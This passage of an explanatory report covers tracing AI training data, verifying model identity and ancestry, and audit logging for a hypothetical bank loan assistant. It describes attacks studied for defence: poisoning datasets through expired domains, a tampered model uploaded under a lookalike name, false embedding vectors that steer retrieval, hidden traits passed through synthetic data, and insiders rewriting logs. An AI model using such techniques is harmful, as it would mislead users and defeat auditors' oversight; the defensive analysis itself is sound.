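The link between training data and its original source can break at every step. Filtering programs remove menus and footers, and may remove the copyright notice with them. Deduplication may keep the copy on a site that reposted the article, so the record lists that site as the source. Once the developer joins thousands of documents and cuts them into tokens, nobody can trace a token back to its page unless the program keeps an identifier for each document. The model's weights contain no pointers to documents.

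Keeping training data traceable mostly requires good record-keeping. Whoever compiles the dataset can give each document a permanent identifier and list the duplicates removed in favour of each copy kept. A data loader like Gensyn's, which rebuilds the same stream of text from a seed, then lets an auditor identify the documents used in a given training step. But the auditor can trace those documents back only as far as the organisations that handled them earlier kept records.

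It is harder to tell whether the weights are "derived from" the adviser's page. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting would not usually count as derived from it. Derivation requires some influence, and PROV does not specify how to determine whether there was any. A record can therefore establish that training used the page without establishing that the page affected the model.

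### Datasheets and missing licences

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that each dataset should come with a datasheet, like those electronics makers supply with their components. The compiler records why the dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. For a file of old lending decisions, the datasheet would include which lender made them, over what period, and whether refused applicants are missing. Official guidance has since taken up the idea. According to NTIA, the US Government Accountability Office's framework for federal agencies covers records of where training data came from and how it was prepared.

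A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, so an auditor cannot use it to determine whether the dataset contains a particular person's record. It is also limited by what its compiler knew, and errors spread as people copy and combine datasets.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets, mostly ones used to fine-tune language models (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023). On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and licence error rates exceeded 50%. The team cut the share without a known licence to about 30% by going back to the original papers and repositories, which held much of the information missing from the hosting sites.

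A dataset's licence can be correct and still misrepresent the restrictions on its contents. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video* (2025) covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the content in the widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use.

Permissions to use web pages change over time. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that within a year, site owners had closed off more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a common web dataset. If a record gives a page's terms without a date, an auditor cannot tell whether the crawl respected them.

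### Searching for an answer's sources

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for text that matches a model's answer word for word. The largest model's training data contains about 4.6 trillion tokens.

1. In advance, the institute builds an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase then sit next to each other. A search can halve the remaining range with each comparison, so it takes just over 40 comparisons to find a phrase.
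2. For a given answer, the program finds the longest stretches that occur in the data.
3. It keeps the stretches that are least likely by chance, which favours long ones with rare words.
4. It retrieves documents that contain them and ranks these by how closely they resemble the whole answer.

The process takes a few seconds and shows that certain words were in the training data. This is useful if an author claims that a model has copied a passage, but the institute warns users not to treat a matching document as the cause of the answer. If the loan assistant writes "stable income for at least two years", thousands of pages may contain the phrase, and the model could have learned it from any of them or from pages that make the same point in different words. Training data can also influence an answer without containing matching text. An assistant that refuses applicants from one district may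 have picked up the pattern from thousands of past decisions, none of which states it.

To find out whether a document caused an answer, a tester has to know how the model would have answered without it. The direct test is to remove the document and train the model again. Because rounding alone changes the weights from one run to the next, the tester would need several full training runs with the document and several without.

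Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, g_q the gradient of the loss on the answer q, and N the number of training examples. If the developer had left z out, the loss on q would rise by approximately

(1/N) × g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where H is a matrix describing how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A large positive value means that learning z also made q more likely. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters. In small models, the most influential texts tended to share words with the answer. In larger ones they more often shared its theme.

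*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary keyword search with a gradient method on an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of training text. Keyword search was better at finding passages that contained a given fact, while the gradient method was better at finding the examples that affected whether the model produced it. The passage that contains a fact is therefore often not the one that most influenced the model's output.

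Influence scores are still estimates. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which large language models seldom do, and it estimates the effect of one example at a time. If 500 near-identical pages contain the same lending rule, each may score close to zero because the model would have learned the rule from the other 499. An auditor can use high scores to decide which documents to read first, but would need to retrain the model without those documents to confirm their effect.

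### Guessing from the model's behaviour

Both methods need the training data. An auditor who has only the model can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how surprising the model finds the text x, which has n tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so the auditor flags a text as training data if its loss is below some threshold. But a standard loan disclaimer has a low loss whether or not the model saw that particular copy, because it resembles many others. Other versions of the test correct for this by comparing the loss with another model's or by looking only at the least likely tokens.

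Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. In most settings the methods did barely better than chance. One explanation is that large models usually see each text only once or a few times, so each text leaves little trace. Another is that texts outside the training data often overlap heavily with texts in it.

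Some earlier results looked much better because of how researchers chose their test cases. They used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members (texts in the training data) and later texts as non-members. A method could then succeed by noticing that the later texts mentioned newer events, without detecting whether the model had been trained on a text.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's low loss on a text is evidence that it trained on the text only if the auditor knows how often a model that had never trained on it would give a loss that low. Measuring that rate would require a copy of the model trained without the text, and nobody outside the developer can make one.

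A publisher can avoid this problem by preparing before it posts an article. It writes down 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot, hides it in the page and keeps the rest secret. A model that never trained on the posted string would have only a one in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all 999 others. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of result as evidence of training, along with long passages that a model reproduces word for word. However, a filter may remove the string before training, and a model may not memorise text that appeared only once in its training data. The bank's auditor cannot add strings to old lending decisions after training, and a negative result from any of these tests would not show that the developer left the decisions out.

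### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

The remaining option is to make developers disclose their data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 also requires a summary. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, lists what the summary must include.

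| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source ones | Developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California |
| Start date | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market | January 1, 2026 |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name; scraped domains in the top 10% by amount of content (for small firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
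| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type, such as text or images | Volume of data |
| Rights and personal data | How the provider respected opt-outs from data mining; limited information on user data | Whether datasets include protected works or personal information |
| Dates | Period of collection for scraped data | Periods of collection and first use |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; otherwise a description | Whether the developer used it |
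| List of individual works | Not required | Not expressly required |

Neither law would help the bank's auditor much with the lending decisions. If the developer licensed them from a lender, it has to disclose very little on the EU form, because the lender already knows about the deal. If the developer got them from a third party without such a licence, it has to name the dataset only if the dataset is publicly known to exist. The adviser's page would probably not be listed either, since a small site is unlikely to be in the top 10% of domains. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

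Disclosure rules have further gaps. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that providers of models from before August 2025 may state that information is unavailable or too burdensome to supply, if they justify this. California's law does not define the key term "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

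### Published summaries and enforcement

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for EU summaries of training content in January 2026. They found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document with a similar structure, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored all five documents on up to 242 points, assessing transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and usefulness (how easily readers can find and understand it).

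| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft never labelled the document as its EU summary, so the low score may be unfair. The high scores may also be misleading. Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, which the form requires few details about. The evaluators also worked only from the documents, so a complete and well-written summary could score highly even if it were false.

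The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office, so the count excludes any developer that lacked a summary but had joined the talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The requests are a preliminary step, and published accounts up to early December mention no fine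 for a missing summary.

The Commission says that the AI Office will check whether providers have filled in the form correctly, but not whether they used specific content. Members of the public cannot use the office's complaints tool to report breaches of these duties. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a separate channel for companies that build systems on someone else's model, which the bank might be able to use but a refused applicant could not.

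Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to challenge California's disclosure law, AB 2013, arguing that it destroys trade secrets, compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law. Loring (2026) stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges at the appeal hearing on November 18 seemed sceptical of xAI's case. They had published no decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile posted disclosures under the law.

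### The case for and against item-level records

Rights holders say that summaries do not let them enforce their rights. In the EU case *Like Company v Google*, for example, a Hungarian press publisher's lawsuit led a court to ask the EU's Court of Justice, among other things, whether training the Gemini models on press articles was lawful. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court of Justice that the training questions were hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that the publisher's articles had been used. The opinion is not binding, and the articles may not have been used, but a publisher without item-level records has little means of showing whether they were.

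Researchers and journalists want records for other reasons. CAIDP argues that removing certain texts from training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so. The Center for Investigative Reporting filed a brief supporting California's law. The International Business Times UK's *'Strains Credulity'* recounts an example from the brief: after a court struck down a disclosure rule for pregnancy centres, a reporter spent more than a year piecing together similar information from contracts and tax filings.

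Developers reply that the choice of data helps make one model better than another. In its lawsuit, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". A full list of training data that included users' conversations would also publish private material.

Some evidence supports the security objection. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied public image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and put different images at the listed addresses. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in one large dataset. The risk applies mainly to lists that people will download from again, and much less to a record of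 what a developer collected years ago.

These objections apply most strongly to publishing everything, and less to a service for checking whether a particular domain or document is in the data, or to showing the records to an auditor bound to secrecy. A developer could also use the cryptographic methods in the previous section to prove a limited claim about its data. The Commission is considering stronger duties. According to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), the options in its autumn consultation included record-keeping, independent audits, disclosure in court and a rebuttable presumption that a developer used a work. The Commission said it did not yet prefer any of them.

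### Data written by other models

Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, makes all these arrangements harder to apply. Suppose a developer has another model rewrite the adviser's page in ten styles and trains on the results. A complete PROV record would include the original page, the prompt, and the rewriting model's exact version and settings. Without that record, a search for exact matches would probably not lead back to the adviser, because the words have changed.

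When one model rewrites text to train another, it adds what it learned from its own training data, which may include a third model's output. An auditor can trace the data back only as far as the first model whose developer kept no records or will not share them. The EU form asks for a general description of the data used to train a generating model that is not on the market, but only if the provider knows it and rights holders need it. Even willing developers have found this part of the form difficult. Hugging Face left out the field for models on the market and put their names under the next heading, and Blankvoort and colleagues gave that part of its summary zero for usefulness. Developers also collect synthetic text by accident, since many web pages now contain unlabelled chatbot output.

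An auditor may not be able to tell what a model will learn from synthetic text by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained another copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a file of synthetic loan applications therefore still needs to know which model wrote them, and whether it started from the same weights as the model under audit.

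## Identifying a model and its ancestry

To find out whether two models started from the same weights, an auditor first needs a reliable way to tell models apart. A product name is not enough. The name "loan assistant" covers a base model, any fine-tuning, the compression format of the weights, the bank's instructions to the model (the system prompt), the tools the model can call, the filters around it and the documents it can search. The bank or the developer can change any of these without changing the name.

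*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical health chatbot whose users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. To fix this, the engineers rewrite the instructions of a separate safety model and add a line to the chatbot's system prompt. The main model stays the same, but an auditor who tested the chatbot before the fix tested a different system.

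An auditor of the loan assistant would need the following to fix a version.

| Part | What to record | Who can supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Exact version; hashes of the weights, configuration and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | Hash of the changed weights; which model they started from | Developer |
| Compression | Number format and method; hash of the compressed files | Developer |
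| Serving software | Version, prompt template, temperature and other sampling settings | Developer, partly the bank |
| System prompt | Full text | Bank |
| Tools | Names, versions and permissions | Bank |
| Filters | Versions and thresholds; instructions, if the filter is itself a model | Both |
| Document store | Hashes of the texts and of the index used to search them; who can edit them | Bank |

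Each entry also needs the dates it was in use, or nobody can work out which version handled the application in March. The bank could hash the whole list to get a single identifier that changes whenever any entry does. It could complete the list only if the developer published a hash of the weights.

### Signing the files

In *Signing the Future* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, explains that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. Names are also easy to copy. Several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offer Llama models, but only one of those accounts belongs to Meta. Security researchers uploaded malicious copies from other accounts to show that users should not rely on a name.

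*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the foundation's remedy, a standard format for signing models. Sigstore's program *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) implements the format in four steps.

1. **Hash the files.** The publisher's program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokeniser as well as the weights, and lists each file name with its hash.
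2. **Sign the list.** One signature covers the whole list, so changing, adding or removing a file breaks the match. The publisher can sign with a private key of its own. Alternatively, it can log in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account.
3. **Log the signature.** Sigstore records the event in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. A publisher that watches the log can notice if somebody else signs a model in its name. Publishers who sign with their own keys skip this step.
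4. **Verify before loading.** The user's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed list.

The last step works only if the user knows which signer to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions, for example, tell users of its Granite models to look for the address granite.preview@ibm.com. In 2023 Mithril Security altered an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, one letter away from the real developer, EleutherAI. Google (2023) argued that signing makes such attacks detectable, because the altered model either fails verification or can be traced to the attacker. But the attacker could have signed the model as EleuterAI, and a user who overlooked the missing letter would have seen a valid signature.

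Adoption of model signing has begun but is uneven. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac hopes that programs such as PyTorch will eventually check signatures automatically and refuse to load a model that fails. For now, users have to run the check themselves or trust that the site they downloaded from has done so.

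A valid signature shows who signed a model's bytes, but not how the signer made them or whether they are safe. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a checkpoint. If a company signed the model from such a run, the signature would still be valid.

A model's signature also doesn't cover converted copies. A 4-bit copy has different bytes from the original, so whoever compresses the model has to sign a further statement that the copy is a compressed version of the original. The current format holds one statement per file, and Maruseac expects that a model with a long history would need tens of files. His group has proposed a single file with one signed statement on each line, but somebody could then delete a line, such as a poor test result, without invalidating the rest. In July 2026 the group was still looking for a better design.

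None of this helps the bank directly, because it rents the model and never receives the files.

### Recording how the files were made

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a piece of software was built. Its *Build* levels require progressively better evidence. For a model, the "build" would be a training run or a conversion.

| Level | What the builder must have | What it guards against |
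| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of who built the package, by what process and from what main inputs | Honest mistakes; the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | The same record, generated and signed by a hosted build platform | Changes after the build |
| 3 | A hardened platform, on which builds cannot affect one another and the builder's own code cannot reach the signing key | Changes during the build |

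The sabotaged checkpoint shows the difference between the top two levels. At level 2, the platform would sign a record of the training run, but the interns could still interfere with the run while it was in progress. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent one person from interfering with another's runs.

SLSA takes far less computation than replaying the training, because the auditor trusts the platform's record. That trust is harder to justify when a large developer trains on its own cluster, because the same company then operates the platform and builds the model. An outside auditor would have to examine the platform before relying on its signature. Neither an accurate record nor a successful replay would expose poisoned documents in the training data.

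### Bills of materials and system cards

A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of the models in a system with their versions, the models those came from, the datasets and the software libraries. If a dataset turns out to be faulty, a company with complete lists can find every model trained on it. OpenSSF wants to use a program called GUAC to generate the lists automatically from signed records, so that nobody has to reconstruct them from spreadsheets.

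A system card is a longer document for people. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, divide its usual contents into four categories:

- what the system is and what it is for
- the model and its data
- how well it performed in tests
- its known limitations and biases

One proposal is to add a diagram of the whole system, a log of known hazards with the safeguard against each, and a dated history of changes.

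Developers fill in these cards about their own products. Under Red Hat's proposal, a program would draw most of the entries from systems that engineers already use, such as the model register and filter settings, then check the card against a standard form and sign it. A customer could refuse to install any system whose card lacked a required entry. These checks show that a field has been filled in, but not that the entry is true. Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that buyers often cannot check a card's claims, because most cards reveal little about the training data or how the developer cleaned it.

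In 2025 Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that most published cards also focused on the model and omitted the serving software, caches, connections to data and access controls. They give examples but do not count the omissions. They note that an assistant that searches documents may be at more risk from badly set permissions on its document store than from its model. They also state, without giving a source, that more than half of Hugging Face's repositories are incompletely documented.

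*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, which are short documents that each describe a single model. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and an auditor needs the last two. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, so the gaps affect fewer users than a count of models would suggest. The study measured whether sections had content, which is only weak evidence of their accuracy. There is even less evidence on bills of materials for AI.

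### Inferring an undeclared ancestor

When a developer does not say which model it started from, an auditor who has the weights of both the model and its suspected parent can compare them. The units in a hidden layer can swap places without changing the model's answers, as long as their connections move with them. If two models are trained from different random starting weights, there is no reason to expect similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's ordering of units.

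*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The auditor measures how similar the two models' weights are, then shuffles the units of one model at random m times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If k of the shuffled versions are at least as similar as the original,

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is as similar as the original, p is 1/100, which means that two independently trained models would produce so strong a match at most 1% of the time. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models, the method identified every related pair. A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units before release. The paper offers a second version that first pairs up units that respond alike. This version resists shuffling but does not give an exact error rate. Neither version shows which model came first,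 or whether both descend from a third.

An auditor without the weights has to compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to the suspected descendant, the suspected parent and a set of unrelated models, and counts how often the descendant's next token matches each other model's. All language models agree on some tokens because they learn from similar text, so the test reports a relationship only if the descendant agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models.

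On two collections with more than 600 models in total, this test missed 10–20% of true descendants (a recall of 80–90%), and 5–10% of the models it flagged were not descendants (a precision of 90–95%). The share of false flags would be higher for an auditor who screened many models of which few were related. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters. Training a base model much further will probably make its descendant harder to recognise.

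### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In the best-known recent case, the evidence was much cruder than either test. On March 19, 2026, the code editor company Cursor released a programming model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) attributed the model's quality to a "first continued pretraining run" but did not name the model it started from. According to Benzinga's *Cursor Faces Backlash*, a developer examined the traffic between the editor and Cursor's servers and found an internal identifier that pointed to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

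Moonshot and Cursor both confirmed within days that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now describes how the company chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, after comparing candidates on its own tests.

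The base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, a Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That may explain why its benchmark scores differ from Kimi's, and it would have made a comparison of their outputs less reliable. Comparing the weights would have required Cursor's cooperation. An identifier in network traffic is a useful lead, but a developer can easily rename it and a leftover label can be wrong, so it would have been weak evidence without the companies' confirmation.

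An auditor can't fully trace a model's training data if its base model is undisclosed. Composer 2 learned from the data Moonshot used as well as the data Cursor added, so even careful documentation of Cursor's additions would be incomplete. Composer 2.5 has the same declared ancestor, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data Cursor added as undisclosed.

### Signed documents with the wrong index

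Even when every file has a valid signature, the files may not match one another. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) reports this problem in document stores.

Suppose the loan assistant looks up the bank's lending rules before it answers. A second, smaller model converts each passage of the rules into a vector, a list of a few hundred or more numbers that represents the passage's meaning. It also converts the question into a vector, and the program retrieves the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The program compares only vectors at this stage.

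Computing vectors takes time, so publishers often supply them with the text and sign the whole package. The signature shows who published the package, but not that the vectors represent the text. A dishonest insider at the publisher could leave every lending rule correctly worded and supply false vectors. A reviewer reading the rules would find nothing wrong, and the signature would be valid, but the assistant would retrieve the wrong rule for some questions.

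The obvious check is to recompute each vector and compare. Honest results differ slightly between machines because of rounding, so the check has to allow some difference. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis show how to calculate what that allowance costs. For each question, let θ_g be the angle between the question's vector and that of the right passage, and θ_c the angle to the nearest wrong one. The question is exposed if

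θ_c − θ_g < α

where α is the largest error the check accepts. If the right passage is 40° away and the nearest wrong one 44°, a check that allows 2.6° protects the question, but one that allows 8° does not. The next table gives the share of exposed questions in a standard English test set, for two models that produce vectors. It counts only questions for which the right passage would normally come first.

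| Error allowed | BGE-M3 | MiniLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

The last row shows results for the allowance needed to accept nearly all honest vectors from MiniLM when one side computes them in 8-bit arithmetic and the other in 32-bit. The table assumes the attacker knows the exact question. If the attacker knows only similar questions, the figures in the last row fall to 81% and 44%. In a test of a full system with 100 questions, the attack cut correct answers from 75 to 39 under the 25° allowance. Under the 2.6° allowance, 74 were still correct.

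The safest remedy is for the user to discard the publisher's vectors and compute new ones from the text. Computing them for a collection of 1,745 short passages with the smaller of the two models took 73 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

Large databases often store vectors as compressed codes that each cover a range of values. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend recomputing the codes and requiring an exact match, except where the checker's result is so close to the boundary between two codes that rounding could change the code. The checker then overwrites the stored codes with its own. On three types of machine, this check accepted every untampered vector in the samples. Replacing the codes without comparing them would be just as safe but would not reveal tampering.

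Comparing codes works only if the checker knows exactly how the publisher produced the vectors. The signed list should therefore include the version of the model that computed them, its tokeniser, the length at which it truncates passages, how it combines and scales its numbers, and the hash of the table of codes. The checker should get that table from someone other than the publisher.

Both authors work for securagen.ai, which sells software in this area, though they have released their code and data. They tested two vector models on English collections of up to 57,638 documents, and other collections would give different exposure figures. The remedy covers only the match between text and vectors. If the insider rewrote a lending rule instead, the rule's recomputed vector would match the false text, so the bank would still need someone to approve each change to the wording.

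## Recording what a deployed system did

Once every part of the loan assistant has an identifier, the bank can tell which version was running when it refused an applicant in March. To answer the applicant's complaint in September, it also needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events that lets someone reconstruct what the system did. This record has to include the input the model received, because the bank can't reproduce the decision without it.

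*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was answering, which instructions and settings were active, and who had approved them. Ojewale and colleagues say that in many organisations this information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads.

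### The record of one decision

For an assistant that only reads an application and makes a recommendation, a usable record is fairly short.

| What to record | Example | What an investigator can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and case number | Application 4417, March 12, 10:42 | Which other records belong to this decision |
| Input | The exact text the model received, including the instructions | Whether the income figure was right |
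| Version and settings | The system's identifier, the temperature and the seed | Whether a rerun gives the same answer |
| Output | "Refuse", with the stated reasons | What the officer saw |
| Human action | The officer confirmed the refusal at 11:06 | Whether a person made the final decision |

Suppose the bank turns the assistant into an agent, a system that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. It can now request credit reports, look up lending rules, email applicants to ask for payslips and pass suspicious cases to a second agent that checks for fraud. Each step can go wrong, so the log needs more kinds of entry.

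| Event | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Tool call | The tool and its version, the parameters, the result and any error |
| Retrieved document | The search, the passage it returned and the passage's hash |
| Message to another agent | Sender, recipient, full text and reply |
| Permission | What the agent could do at that moment, who allowed it and until when |
| Human approval | Who approved the step, when, and what the screen showed them |

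Logging a tool call's parameters matters because the call can succeed and still be wrong. If the agent requested a credit report for another person with the same name, a reviewer could catch the mistake from a log entry that included the date of birth used in the request, but not from one that said only "credit report: received".

In *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out that current logging standards for AI cover prompts, responses, tool calls and delays, but omit what the user did before and after the request. The team recorded both in a university programming course with 35 students and four assignments. In 37 of the 140 combinations of student and assignment, the AI interaction log was empty, so it could not be used to determine whether the student was managing without help or was stuck. A record of the code students had run made it possible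 to tell in some of these cases.

A loan officer who clicks "confirm" may have studied the file or may have accepted the system's recommendation without reading the file. An auditor could better test the bank's claim that a person makes every final decision if the log also recorded which documents the officer opened and for how long.

Guidance from an international AI safety meeting held in Singapore in May 2026 includes a principle of auditability that divides responsibility for these records. An agent's developer builds its logging, which should cover inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and written reasoning. The developer should also give users a way to see what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to how the agent is used, protects the logs and sets up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep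 their records consistent, even across companies.

All three jobs would fall to the bank, because it built, deploys and coordinates the assistant. Under the principle, the developer of the underlying model has no logging job, although only the developer can record the batch size and the exact weights in use on its servers.

### Four entries in a hash chain

The bank keeps its own log, so an auditor has to consider whether somebody changed it after the complaint arrived. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry itself and on the previous hash:

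h_t = H(h_(t−1), entry_t)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which outputs a string of 64 characters, but a toy function is enough to show the mechanism. Each entry is represented by a number, entry_t. The starting value h_0 is 0, and h_t is the remainder when 10 × h_(t−1) + entry_t is divided by 97. Suppose the assistant recommended approval but the officer refused, and an insider later edits entry 2 so that the assistant appears to have recommended refusal.

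| Entry | Event | Original number | Original hash | Number after the edit | Hash after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Application arrives | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Assistant recommends approval (edited to "refusal") | 45 | 68 | 46 | 69 |
| 3 | Officer refuses | 70 | 71 | 70 | 81 |
| 4 | Letter goes to the applicant | 83 | 17 | 83 | 20 |

The original h_2 is the remainder when 10 × 12 + 45 = 165 is divided by 97, which is 68. The edit to entry 2 changes h_2 and every later hash, although entries 3 and 4 stay the same. If the insider edits the entry but leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch at entry 2.

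An insider who can edit the log can probably replace the hashes too. If they change 68, 71 and 17 to 69, 81 and 20, the chain is consistent again, and only somebody who already holds the old final hash, 17, can detect the change. The bank could therefore send its latest hash to the auditor or an independent timestamping service every night. An insider could still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent, but changes to earlier entries would be detectable.

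An outside copy also reveals when a log has lost its last entries. The remaining entries still form a valid chain, so an auditor who recomputes it also needs the final hash or the number of entries from another source to detect the loss. Ojewale and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in saying that auditors can detect it by recomputing the chain.

A copy of the hash can't reveal an event that the software never logged. If the agent had also requested a credit report and the software had failed to log the request, the four entries and their hashes would be the same. To find such a gap, an auditor has to compare the log with someone else's records, such as the credit bureau's list of requests or the developer's bills.

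### Overhead and tampering tests

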